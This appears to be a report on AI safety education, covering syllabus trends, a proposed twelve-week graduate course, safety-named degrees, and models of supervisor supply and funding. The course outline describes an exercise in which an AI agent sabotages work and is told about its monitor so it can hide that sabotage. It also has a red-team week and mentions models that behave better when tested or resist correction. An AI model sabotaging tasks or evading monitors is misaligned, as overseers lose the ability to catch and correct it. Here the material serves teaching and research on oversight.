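| Learning what people want | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Badly specified rewards | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Supervising very capable systems | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Interpretability | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Attacks and unusual inputs | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Formal verification | | | ✓ | | | |
| Fairness and privacy | | | ✓ | | | |
| Economic effects | | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
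| Military uses | | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Law and policy | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Goal misgeneralisation and deception | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Monitoring a model that may be untrustworthy | | | | | ✓ | ✓ |

Syllabuses came to spend less time on the theory of ideal agents because AI developed differently from how theorists had pictured it. In 2015, nobody knew how people would build a highly capable system, so it was reasonable to study an agent with an explicit goal and perfect logic. By 2022, the most impressive systems were neural networks, and nobody had written down their goals, if they had any. Ngo still gave part of a week to agent foundations, but the Oxford, Harvard and MIT outlines omit the topic.

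Courses now mostly cover corrigibility under other headings. A student in 2026 may never see the word in a lecture title but will study deception and monitoring, which matter largely because a deceptive model could avoid correction. This change has a drawback, since a student who learns only to detect bad behaviour may never ask why a capable system would resist shutdown or what sort of system wouldn't.

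Formal verification needs an exact statement of what a system must do. An engineer can write one for a car that must stay in its lane, but not for a chatbot that must be honest. Course designers may have dropped fairness and privacy to concentrate on risks specific to very capable AI. *About This Course* (2024), the introduction to an alignment course, argues that most present harms result directly from what people designed AI to do, whereas AGI would add new kinds of risk. This is a reasonable way to limit one course, as long as students can learn about the other harms elsewhere.

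Some topics have stayed on the syllabus while the material taught under them has been replaced. In 2016, a unit on human preferences would have covered inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. Students now learn reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead, because companies use it.

Some parts of a syllabus therefore go out of date faster than others. The mathematics has barely changed, and Leike's list and the entry requirements at Oxford and Harvard all include probability and the basics of neural networks. A good statement of a problem can also last. Reward hacking was as important at Harvard in 2025 as in the *Concrete Problems* paper nine years earlier. Methods go out of date much faster. The five papers Harvard students had to read before the September 2025 lecture on training language models were all from 2022 or later.

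*AGI Safety Fundamentals* changed even faster. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023) lists the weekly titles for the cohort after the 2022 version. Four of the seven main weeks had a new subject, although one of these subjects had only moved from a later week. Ngo's general week on goals and misalignment had become two, on badly specified rewards and goal misgeneralisation, and a new week covered adversarial techniques for supervising AI.

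Universities often approve courses a year or more before teaching them. A department should seek approval for a course on lasting problems, such as "supervising systems more capable than the supervisor", and let whoever teaches it that year choose the papers and software. The teacher should expect to replace perhaps a third of the readings each year. This is a guess based on the changes above, and it could be too low if research speeds up.

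### Mathematics or experiments

Leike told undergraduates to choose mathematics and theoretical computer science over applied courses. Barak required students to be comfortable with proofs but had them spend most of their time on experiments. Proofs teach students to state every assumption, and many students can work through the same one without a computing budget. Experiments are closer to advertised jobs, and their results can surprise students.

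AI tools complicate the choice, because they can now do much of either kind of homework. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, describes a course at the University of Washington Bothell where language models could complete most of the assignments. Pisan kept the classical topics, required students to use AI, and had them build a language model from scratch so that they would understand the tool. The students also endorsed a "Student Bill of AI Rights", which requires the teacher to complete any AI-generated assignment himself before giving it to them. This was only one class, and some students still objected to the AI-generated materials. But the rule is a good one, because a teacher who has done the assignment knows whether it works and how long it takes.

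Barak also encouraged students to use AI, and expected more ambitious work in return. For grading, Rinberg wanted assignments that were hard to do and easy to check. Reproducing the main figure of a paper met both criteria in 2025, and the required twist stopped students from just running an AI coding agent on the paper's published code. He thought better tools might one day make this too easy as well. A teacher in 2026 should assume that this has happened, and ask students to find the conditions under which a result fails. Rinberg thinks universities are well placed to do this kind of testing, because many AI safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked".

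A graduate course for future technical researchers should probably be mostly experiments, with a few proofs that students explain aloud. Students could have an AI system write a proof, but they would have to answer questions about it themselves.

### One lecture or a whole term

A single lecture can reach students who would never choose a safety course. A teacher posting as tae on the Effective Altruism Forum had at most an hour and a half with more than 50 new AI graduate students in their required introductory course, and could assign up to four hours of reading. The teacher planned to start with AI's new capabilities, then cover misuse, failures of cooperation and misaligned goals, and end with ideas for governance and research. The teacher hoped that students would at least be able to discuss safety sensibly, and that a few would consider it when choosing a research topic.

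A one-hour lecture has little time for objections, though the subject attracts many. *1hr talk intro to AGI safety* uses part of the hour to explain that worrying about human extinction doesn't mean opposing technology, just as a nuclear engineer can worry about the chain reaction without opposing nuclear power. The hour leaves no time for students to try anything themselves.

A term-long course can take a lot of staff time to reach few students. Harvard's reached about 65 people and needed a professor, four teaching fellows and many guest speakers. Most of the students already cared enough about the subject to complete a piece of research before the first class. Oxford's arrangement is a good compromise for a department with one willing lecturer, because anybody could attend the mornings and only a small group needed lab places.

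If a department can run both the lecture and the term-long course, the lecture should come first and be compulsory. It would take one afternoon a year, and it would draw applicants to the course from students who had never joined a student group.

### Risk arguments or methods

Ngo spent three weeks on why advanced AI might be dangerous before covering any technical proposals. A student who starts with methods may learn to measure how often a model refuses requests without knowing which refusals matter. But three weeks of argument without experiments will put off some good engineers, and forecasts go out of date. One of Ngo's 2022 readings concluded that the computing power needed for AI that could do highly important work would probably be affordable within four decades. The MIT group now studies trends in the length of tasks AI can complete.

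Hendrycks's order of topics makes it easier for sceptics to stay in the course, because a student can accept that classifiers should resist attacks without having an opinion about extinction. But if the argument about extinction comes only in the final week, students will have chosen their projects before hearing it.

It seems better to pair each argument with a relevant experiment. Students can discuss why an AI system might pursue the wrong goal in the same week as they train a small one that does, then debate whether they can learn anything about large systems from it. They should also read the critics, as students did at Columbia. The Harvard students who wanted more chance to challenge assumptions had a good point, particularly since several speakers worked for the companies under discussion. Barak told students about his own position at OpenAI and suggested whom they could approach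 if it troubled them. He also tried to avoid what *Learnings from AI safety course so far* calls "canned talks" by fitting each guest to what students had already seen. Two students could also prepare the strongest objections to each guest's work beforehand and have 20 minutes to present them.

### A twelve-week graduate syllabus

The following course is for about 24 students in the first year of a technical master's or doctorate. Like Harvard's and Oxford's students, they should know probability, be able to program in Python and have trained a simple neural network. They meet for three hours a week and spend about eight more hours on coursework, working in groups of three on anything that needs a lot of computing.

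| Week | Topic | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What could go wrong | Choose an AI product and explain how each of the five "concrete problems" could arise in it, or why one couldn't. |
| 2 | Training language models | Train a small open model further on people's comparisons of its answers, then find something it does worse than before. |
| 3 | Badly specified rewards | Write a reward for a cleaning robot in a grid world. Swap with another group and find a way to score well while leaving the room dirty. |
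| 4 | Goal misgeneralisation | Train an agent in mazes with the exit always in one corner, then move the exit and explain what the agent does. Submit a one-page project proposal. |
| 5 | Shutdown | Prove that deferring to the human is best in the off-switch game. Drop one assumption and work out the new answer at the whiteboard. |
| 6 | Supervising stronger models | Train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. Report how much of the gap it closes, from five random starting points. |
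| 7 | Attacks and defences | Half the groups try to make a model break its rules and half defend it. Count both the successful attacks and the harmless requests refused. |
| 8 | Interpretability | Use activation patching to find which part of a model matters for one kind of answer, and repeat with randomly chosen parts. Bring a first project result. |
| 9 | Monitoring | Build a monitor that selects 50 of 1,000 records of an AI agent's work for a person to read. Some contain sabotage. |
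| 10 | Catching false results | Find the faults that the teacher has hidden in an AI-written research report, and rerun its main comparison. |
| 11 | Government | Write a two-page memo recommending one action that a particular regulator has the power to take. |
| 12 | Projects | Present a poster, then answer ten minutes of questions alone. |

In the week 4 task, an agent that walks to the usual corner after the exit moves might have learned to go to the corner, or it might just be lost. Students can check by adding walls to the maze. If the agent finds its way round them and still ends up in the corner, it can navigate well but is heading for the wrong place. If it bumps into the walls, the students have shown only that it copes badly with unfamiliar mazes. The same distinction matters with large models, where people often describe an ordinary mistake as a hidden goal.

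Suppose 20 of the 1,000 records in week 9 contain sabotage. A person who read 50 at random would find one on average (50 × 20 ÷ 1,000), while a monitor that included 15 of the 20 in its selection would catch 75%. The teacher then gives the agent a description of the monitor and asks it to hide its sabotage better. If the monitor now catches only 6, or 30%, the students have learned that their first figure applied to an agent that hadn't been told about the monitor, and they should report both figures.

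For week 10, the teacher could give students a report containing the faults that Epoch AI found in GPT-5.6 Sol's work, such as leaving out repeated training runs. Students would also get the training logs, because they couldn't count the missing runs from the report alone.

Projects start in week 4 and run for eight weeks, about twice as long as at Harvard. Each group meets the teacher or an assistant for half an hour after submitting its proposal and again after its first result, or eight hours of meetings for eight groups. Harvard reimbursed each group up to about $50 for the midterm and $500 for the final project, and most students spent much less. At those rates, eight groups would need at most $2,800 for seven computing tasks each and $4,000 for projects, or $6,800 in total. A sponsor may cover some of this. The company Thinking Machines, for example, gave students on UC San Diego's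 *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) access to its service for training models.

Half the marks come from the weekly tasks, which are pass or fail. The project is worth 40%, and the last 10% is for comments on two other groups' proposals. Stanford also gives 10% for peer review in CS 120, one of its newer AI safety courses. At Harvard, students apparently ignored one another's proposals when nothing depended on reading them. Students may use any AI tool for any task, but each week the teacher picks four students to explain their work without AI. Those who can't explain it convincingly have to redo the task.

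The course leaves out fairness, economics and weapons. A student who wants to work in policy would need a different course, with far more policy work than a single memo. This course has only one week of serious mathematics. A department with strong theorists could use week 7 for Carey's reply to the off-switch game and have students work through the case of the misplaced minus sign.

A department with only five days could follow Oxford's example and teach weeks 3 and 4 on Monday, week 2 on Tuesday, week 8 on Wednesday and week 11 on Thursday. It could then use Friday for week 10, which requires no guest speakers, though the teacher must prepare a flawed report.

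## From single courses to degrees

Oxford ran its five-day safety course in October 2025 with one lecturer, three teaching assistants and some guests. If the lecturer had left that summer, the university could have cancelled the course without harming any student's degree. But a university that admits students to a degree has to keep teaching them until they finish, even if staff leave.

### Why degrees take longer

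A degree needs approval from people who will not teach it. British universities approve their own degrees through internal committees, while a public university in the United States may need permission from a state board. Georgia Tech (2026) announced a new online master's degree in AI after the board that governs Georgia's public universities approved it. Approval committees generally want to know what every student must learn, who will teach and examine it, and whether enough students will pay the fees.

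Cambridge's part-time master's in AI ethics has all these parts. Students take four compulsory modules and need an average mark of at least 60 to go on to a dissertation, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*. A degree committee approves each dissertation topic, and examiners can add an oral examination. The course has about 65 places and roughly four applications for each, so its fee income is fairly safe.

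Writing enough material is probably harder than getting permission. A British master's degree normally carries 180 credits, each representing about ten hours of work. A twelve-week course with three hours of classes and eight hours of coursework a week takes 132 hours, or about 13 credits. Filling a whole master's with AI safety would take roughly nine such courses, plus a 60-credit dissertation. Harvard needed a professor and four teaching fellows for one course. In 2018, when Stanford and Columbia each had a single course, probably no university had the staff for nine.

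The admissions calendar adds about another year. In October 2026, Oxford announced a master's on governing AI, and its first students will start in the 2027–28 academic year. York's doctoral training centre passed the first stage of a national competition in April 2023 and took its first students 17 months later. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016, but its master's didn't take its first students until October 2021, according to the university.

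### Safe and Trusted AI at King's and Imperial

Two British centres for doctoral training (CDTs) have safe AI in their names. The Geospatial AI CDT's *What is a CDT?* explains that to win funding for such a centre, a university must show that the country needs people with the training it would offer. Bidders normally show this with letters from companies, which may promise cash, internships or the use of their facilities. In 2015, few companies would have signed a letter saying they needed graduates in long-term AI safety.

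King's College London leads the older centre, Safe and Trusted AI, with Imperial College London as its partner. Imperial College London's *Safe & Trusted AI CDT* (2019) announced the centre on 1 March 2019. The following year, Toni's *At least 12 PhD studentships available* (2020) advertised at least 12 funded places a year. The centre has since admitted a fifth group, so it has probably trained about 60 students. Each student takes a four-year PhD at King's or Imperial, depending on their main supervisor, and joins the others for technical classes, ethics training and a group project with companies.

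The centre focuses on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and rules explicitly so that people or software can check them. Suppose a warehouse robot moves around a grid of 100 squares and must never enter a square where a person is standing. A program can check the robot's next move for all 10,000 combinations of the robot's position and the person's. If no move breaks the rule, the robot is safe as long as its sensors are right and the person doesn't step into its path at the same moment.

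Doing this for a language model is much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word requests. Verification software can rule out enormous numbers of cases at once, so the number of requests does not necessarily make the problem unsolvable. A bigger obstacle is that a harmful answer has no exact definition. The Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts* defines a safe system as one with "some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", which suits the robot much better than the language model.

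Most of the centre's stated programme is therefore not closely related to the risks of advanced AI, though some student projects are more relevant. *PhD studentships on Responsible AI at King's College London* (Quercia, 2024) advertised a project on formal techniques for constitutional AI, the method of training a model on written principles. One of the centre's students, Israel Mason-Williams, has worked with Microsoft Research on how large models' behavioural tendencies affect their reasoning.

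The centre's main funding seems to have run out. King's bid for a successor, "Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI", reached the last 32 in the 2023 competition but apparently failed, since the Safe and Trusted AI CDT's later advertisement, *Apply Now*, offered at least four places for "aligned" students, who are funded from elsewhere. Existing students keep their places at King's or Imperial, but a centre that depends on one grant is less permanent than a department.

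### Safe AI at York

York won in the same competition. Its centre, SAINTS, took its first students in September 2024 and aims to admit about 12 a year until it reaches 60. Students can come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, health sciences, law, philosophy or sociology, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*, and those who can't program attend a boot camp first. The PhD takes four years, and students spend much of the first six months on taught courses and teamwork. They later spend time with a company or public body, and finish with an 80,000-word thesis.

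Applicants to SAINTS don't need to propose a project or find a willing supervisor, which is hard in a new field. York assesses anonymised forms, invites the best candidates to a day of group discussions and interviews, and settles the projects after making offers.

York's approach comes from safety engineering. In its winning bid, outlined by UKRI (2023), Britain's public research funder, the team gave the example of an AI cancer-screening service that has to adapt to new medical knowledge without endangering patients. To show that such a service is safe enough for a particular use, an engineer would make an argument backed by evidence, called a safety case. If the service missed 80 of 1,000 known cancers in a trial, for instance, the engineer could argue that it misses about 8%. But once the hospital retrains the software or buys different scanners, the trial is evidence only about the old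 system. SAINTS's two research themes are how to keep safety cases up to date and the safety of systems that act with less and less human supervision.

At the launch, the centre's director said that safety methods already existed, so "we don't need to reinvent the wheel" (University of York). This is a reasonable view of hospitals and of air traffic control, which one of SAINTS's partners runs, but it is more doubtful for a very capable AI system. Unlike a hospital scanner, a language model might behave better when it can tell that somebody is testing it, in which case a good result would be weak evidence about how it behaves in use.

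York does not list loss of control over AI systems more capable than people as a topic, but several of its topics bear on the problem, including human oversight, monitoring and safe retraining. Two of the first dozen papers on its reading list for applicants, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, are standard reading in long-term AI safety, while others are about sepsis treatment, legal personality and social inequality. A York student could write a good thesis on whether a language model stays safe as it keeps learning, which is close to what Oxford wanted its senior researcher to study in 2026. Another could spend four years on driverless cars. Nobody has had time to finish the four years yet, so there are no graduates from whom to judge which kind of thesis is more common.

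### Master's degrees and a certificate

At master's level, universities have mostly chosen to teach ethics and governance. When Cambridge launched its degree, Stephen Cave, the Leverhulme Centre's executive director, said in Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* that many of AI's risks, such as bias and injustice, were "much more immediate than a robot revolt". The degree is for working people, who come to Cambridge for four separate weeks over two years and attend online sessions in between.

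Two people with the same degree could have spent very different amounts of time on AI safety. Safety is one of seven areas in a module worth 14% of the final grade, and the relationship between near-term and long-term challenges is another. If all seven count equally, these two make up 4% of the grade. The dissertation is worth 50%, so a student who wrote it on long-term AI safety would raise the total to 54%.

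The International Programme on AI Evaluation, which ran from February to May 2026, was much closer to what AI safety employers want. Evaluation means testing what AI systems can do and how they behave. The programme lasted 150 hours, mostly online, and ended with a week in Valencia. *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026) reports that the organisers chose 40 of more than 600 applicants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for everything. The teachers included people from the UK government's AI safety institute, Google DeepMind and the safety organisations Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

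Participants did a small project for each module, then designed an original evaluation in teams under a mentor. They earned a diploma worth 15 European credits, a quarter of a full-time year. The organisers saw this as a trial for the first master's degree in the field and hoped to start one in the next academic year. José Hernández-Orallo, the professor behind the programme, holds posts at the Universitat Politècnica de Valencia and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, so he would be well placed to start the degree. He would still need permanent staff, because visitors from DeepMind who come to give talks can't easily supervise 40 dissertations.

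Oxford and Imperial will both start master's degrees for future policy specialists in 2027. Oxford's MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence takes 12 months and combines law and politics with some computing. Students apply what they learn to a real problem in a group project, according to the University of Oxford's *A new MSc where you can lead the governance of AI*. Imperial's MSc in AI, Economics and Policy is for people who want to work on regulation, competition or corporate compliance. Students may do an internship instead of an individual research project, according to Lee and Singleton's *Imperial launches UK's first master's degree*.

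These two degrees could help with employers' complaint in 2025 that technically strong candidates didn't understand government, but neither has loss of control as a stated focus. Nor do two degrees that were due to start in September 2026, the University of Leeds's MSc in AI Ethics and Society and Leiden University's MSc in The Politics of Artificial Intelligence, which covers safety alongside bias, accountability and rights.

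### Degrees named for AI safety

York's "PhD in Safe AI" appears to be the only degree anywhere with AI safety in its name. The university's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) called it the UK's "first and only multidisciplinary PhD programme" devoted solely to the subject. That claim depends on the word "multidisciplinary", because King's and Imperial already had doctoral students working on safe AI.

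No master's degree named for AI safety or alignment is known in Britain, continental Europe or China, but nobody keeps a complete list, and one could exist at any of a great many universities. Europe alone has hundreds of AI master's degrees, according to the commercial directory Mastersportal (*815 Master's degrees in Artificial Intelligence in Europe*). In China, more than 600 universities had started undergraduate AI programmes by 2026, compared with 35 that had approval in 2018 (Zou, 2026, *Universities cater to AI study demand*).

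A Chinese degree would also be easy to misread, because *anquan* means both safety and security. A course with *anquan* in its title might be about protecting computers from hackers. *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines* (2026), a journal article, argues that universities need to set up disciplines joining AI with safety and security as soon as possible, which suggests that such disciplines are not yet well established.

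### A test for a degree

The name of a degree is a poor guide to its contents, as York and Cambridge both show. It is better to ask three things about the student's actual work:

- Does at least a third of the credit go to long-term AI safety?
- Must the student complete a supervised research project on it?
- Do the supervisors publish on it, and will they stay until the student finishes?

The one-third threshold is a judgement, but a much lower one would include degrees where students only hear a few lectures on AI safety. A doctorate has little or no taught credit, so whether it qualifies depends almost entirely on the thesis. The table assumes that topics within a module, and courses within a degree, count equally.

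| Programme | Share on long-term AI safety | Research project | Staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and Trusted AI (PhD) | Depends on the thesis | Thesis | Strong in logic and verification | Passes for a few theses |
| SAINTS, York (PhD) | Depends on the thesis | Thesis | Strong in the safety of autonomous systems | Passes for some theses |
| Cambridge, AI ethics (master's) | About 4%, or 54% with a dissertation on it | Dissertation with five supervision meetings | Some work on advanced AI | Passes with the right dissertation |
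| International Programme on AI Evaluation (diploma) | Probably a large part, but of only a quarter of a year | Team project with a mentor | Specialists, many of them visitors | Good content, too short for a degree |
| Oxford, law and governance (master's) | Probably small | Group project on a legal, governance or social problem | Led by professors of politics and law | Fails on present plans |
| Imperial, economics and policy (master's) | Probably small | Optional | Led by an economist, with the Department of Computing | Fails on present plans |
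| Chicago, applied AI (master's) | At most 11% | No research project among the core courses | Led by a specialist in teaching applied AI | Fails |

The table includes the University of Chicago's degree because it is an ordinary AI degree with safety in its core. *UChicago launches new master's degree in applied AI* (2026) describes a degree with four core courses and five electives, starting in autumn 2027. One core course covers security, safety and governance together, so the 11% figure, which counts that whole course out of nine, overstates the share of the degree spent on safety.

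No degree in the table passes the test for every student, so a donor or an applicant should consider the supervisor and project, not just the programme. A student at York whose supervisor studies oversight of language models would get better training for long-term AI safety than most students on a degree with "AI safety" in its name.

### Separate degrees or ordinary AI degrees

In *The Future of AI*, a lecture for Berkeley's general AI course, Stuart Russell argued against treating AI safety as a separate subject: "It isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI." He had held a similar view for years. In April 2015, Quanta Magazine asked him in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* what he meant by his view that his field should aim for AI that is "provably aligned" with human values.

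Russell's reason is technical. Standard methods in search, planning and machine learning take the objective as given. A route planner minimises travel time, and a reinforcement learning system maximises a reward that somebody wrote. Russell thinks that people can't specify objectives correctly, and that a more capable system pursuing a wrong one produces a worse outcome. He wants to drop the assumption of a known objective throughout AI, as the off-switch game did for a single decision. A route planner built this way might ask its passenger before taking a toll road to save two minutes. Dropping the assumption would change nearly every chapter of an AI textbook, so it makes little sense to teach this approach only to students on a different degree.

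Russell's argument is strongest for the many students who will build AI systems without becoming safety researchers. If a tenth of the 815 European master's degrees had a compulsory safety module, and each had 30 students, the modules would reach more than 2,400 people a year, compared with the 12 that SAINTS admits.

The argument is weaker as a guide to training specialists. Russell was describing what AI ought to become, and a department that agrees with him in principle may still give safety a third of one core course. He also made separate provision for safety at Berkeley, through his centre and a course he helped start on controlling artificial general intelligence.

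Supporters of a separate degree can point out that it gives safety its own student places, staff and money, which a department can't quietly move to a more fashionable topic. A separate degree can also combine subjects that a computer science department would not. York's supervisors, for example, include people who know how engineers argue that a system is safe and how courts assign blame for unsafe systems. The evaluation programme's organisers also hoped that academic credentials would help officials recognise people who can judge whether an AI system is safe.

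For technical researchers, though, an ordinary degree has most of these advantages at much lower cost. Suppose a student on a standard British AI master's takes one 13-credit safety course and writes a 60-credit dissertation on safety. Safety then makes up 73 of the 180 credits, or 41%, which passes the first part of the test. The university needs one new course and some willing supervisors instead of nine courses and a new degree. The graduate has a degree title that employers recognise, and if a method goes out of fashion, the department can replace a course without closing a degree.

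A doctoral training centre can work the same way. The students at King's and Imperial get a PhD from an established university department and study alongside others working on safe AI. York's broader intake is useful for regulation and safety assurance, but its lawyers and sociologists would not have the kind of doctorate that Oxford wanted for its senior researcher.

The case for a separate master's is strongest in policy, because an AI degree is unlikely to teach students how regulators make decisions. Oxford and Imperial have already managed to join departments that rarely teach together. Before their first students arrive in 2027, Imperial could offer research projects on how governments should regulate frontier models, and Oxford could set the same problem for one of its groups.

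## Finding supervisors, students and money

Adding AI safety to an ordinary AI degree costs less than starting a new degree, but it still requires people who can supervise theses. Donors can fund more students within a year or so, whereas a new supervisor normally has to finish a doctorate first. The number of supervisors therefore limits how fast universities can train researchers.

### What ten supervisors can produce

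Suppose ten academics supervise doctorates in AI safety. Each has four students, and a doctorate takes five years. These numbers, like the percentages below, are only illustrative. Once the places are full,

students leaving each year = supervisors × students per supervisor ÷ years of study = 10 × 4 ÷ 5 = 8

If 80% of those students finish, 6.4 graduate each year. If half the graduates stay in AI safety, the field gains 3.2 researchers a year, but it gains nobody before the end of year five if all the students start from scratch. Half is close to the share at Berkeley, where about six of 14 graduates from Russell's centre went into technical AI safety.

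The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | New researchers a year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| 20 supervisors instead of 10 | 6.4 |
| 5 students each instead of 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 years of study instead of 5 | 4.0 |
| 90% finish instead of 80% | 3.6 |
| 75% stay in the field instead of 50% | 4.8 |

Of these numbers, only the number of supervisors can keep growing. Even if every student finished and every graduate stayed, ten supervisors would add only eight researchers a year. Few people can write a good thesis in under three years. Supervisors could take more students, but twelve students at three hours a week each would take up 36 hours of a supervisor's week.

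The number of supervisors grows slowly if new ones have to come from the same doctorates. If one graduate in ten becomes a supervisor, that adds 0.64 supervisors a year from year five, or about two every three years. Even if new supervisors take students immediately and nobody leaves, there would be only about 14 supervisors after ten years, and reaching 20 would take more than 17 years. In practice, graduates often spend a few years in temporary research posts before they can supervise.

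One in ten is a reasonable guess. Two of the 14 Berkeley graduates are now professors. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on academics moving to AI companies, cites wider figures from Stanford's AI Index. In 2011, 41.6% of people finishing AI doctorates took academic jobs. By 2022, only 20% did, and some of those jobs would have been temporary.

### How many supervisors there are

Nobody seems to have made a reliable count of academics who supervise AI safety doctorates, but two lists for prospective students give a rough idea. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* had 58 names, with 13 under truthful and honest AI, 11 under interpretability, and only two under the alignment of several AI systems at once. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* had 64 faculty members.

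Only 19 people are on both lists, and 103 are on at least one. With the same assumptions as before, 19 supervisors would add about six researchers a year and 103 would add about 33.

The higher figure is almost certainly too high. The institute's list includes a lecturer at an observatory and a visiting professor at a law school, while the 80,000 Hours list includes someone at a research institute that is not a university. Many of the others probably have most of their students working on other topics. But 19 is too low, because it leaves out people like Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who appears only on the 80,000 Hours list. Neither list has anyone at a mainland Chinese university.

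Applicants should treat both lists as a starting point. Both still show David Krueger at Cambridge, though he is now a professor in Montreal, and the people listed may not have room for another student.

### Losing supervisors to companies

So far the model has not included professors who leave. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share of university researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it reached 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who moved were still in industry five years later.

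If 3.4% of supervisors left each year, the ten would lose about one every three years. At 6.6%, they would lose about two every three years, which would cancel the whole gain from one graduate in ten becoming a supervisor. At that rate, only about seven of the ten would be left before the first graduates arrived.

Professors probably leave less often than these rates suggest, because Akcigit and colleagues count anyone who has published a paper, including doctoral students who join a company after finishing their thesis. But their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and competition for researchers has become fiercer since.

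Pay is an obvious reason to leave academia. In 2021, an AI researcher in the top 1% earned about $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in a university, in 2015 dollars. Many academics also want computing power. Anca Dragan, one of the first professors at Russell's centre, joined DeepMind because she needed data, computing power and a budget for research on the safety of the most capable models, according to 爱范儿. The same article cites The Atlantic's rough count of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies.

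The losses seem to have sped up in 2026. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarises a report by the technology news site The Information. In March, Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind, officially on leave. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply that year and expected most colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He thought it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to research with graduate students who had little equipment.

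A researcher's move from a university to an AI company can still help AI safety. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician, won the most prestigious prize in mathematics in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. OpenAI gained a researcher, and Tsimerman had not been training AI safety students. But if the person leaving already supervises such students, the company gains one researcher and the university loses the several that person would have trained. Frazier (2026) adds in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build.

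Joint posts partly solve the problem of losing professors to companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others have let established academics keep part-time university posts and go on training students. Fortune (2025) found professors divided over whether this was becoming rarer. One at New York University thought it was, because companies were offering millions of dollars for full-time work. A department should probably accept a joint post if it would otherwise lose the professor altogether, but it should agree in writing how many students that person will supervise and give every student a second supervisor from the start, in case the first stops teaching. When Koyejo left for Meta, it was unclear whether he would go on teaching.

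### What the money pays for

Most funding schemes for doctoral training pay for a student's time. The table also includes schemes for courses, research projects and short fellowships, because departments might hope to use them for training.

| Scheme | What it pays for | What it leaves to the department |
|---|---|---|
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | A doctoral student's costs | Admission and supervision |
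| Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship | Fees, living costs and a small research fund | Admission, supervision and most of the computing |
| Oxford technical AI governance studentships | Fees, living costs and a policy co-supervisor | Admission and a technical supervisor |
| Open Philanthropy course development grants | Preparing a new course | Finding somebody to teach it again |
| Britain's Alignment Project | Research projects | Supporting any student whose doctorate outlasts the project |
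| Anthropic's fellowships | Four months of pay and computing | The whole degree |

None of these pays for a permanent professor. In the model, a fellowship mainly raises the number of students per supervisor. If fellowships raised that number from four to five, the field would gain 4 researchers a year instead of 3.2, but only if each supervisor had time for the extra student.

#### Open Philanthropy's fellows

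Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) gives the size of four yearly classes. Each award covered up to five years.

| Class | Fellows | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The 2022 average is low partly because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows. At least one other fellow, Adam Gleave, was already in the fifth year of his doctorate at Berkeley, so he presumably needed less money.

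Fellows had what Open Philanthropy called "a broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable. Lauro Langosco, a student of Krueger's at Cambridge, worked on alignment and on how deep learning systems generalise. Daniel Kunin of Stanford used tools from physics to study how neural networks learn. This work might help with safety, but it is also ordinary machine learning theory.

#### The Buterin fellowships

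The Future of Life Institute named its fellowships after Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. They were part of a wider programme of grants for existential safety, which the institute put at $25 million over several years. At first, only people starting a doctorate in 2022 could apply, according to CHAI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021). The institute later admitted existing students who had no other money for this research. That was sensible, because it helps students who move into AI safety partway through a doctorate.

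The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* covers five years of tuition and fees and provides $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing. Fellows in the United States, Britain and Canada also receive $40,000 a year to live on, the same amount as in 2021, though prices have risen considerably since. Shortlisted applicants can reclaim the cost of applying to up to five universities.

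The institute lists 15 fellows: eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. Six went to Berkeley. One fellow, Zhijing Jin, is already an assistant professor at Toronto and appears on both lists of possible supervisors. Five of the 15 were also Open Philanthropy fellows, so the two schemes supported about 43 different people in the classes listed, roughly the number of students the ten imaginary supervisors would take on in five years.

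The institute did not take applications in autumn 2026. It is reassessing the fellowships and has given no date for their return.

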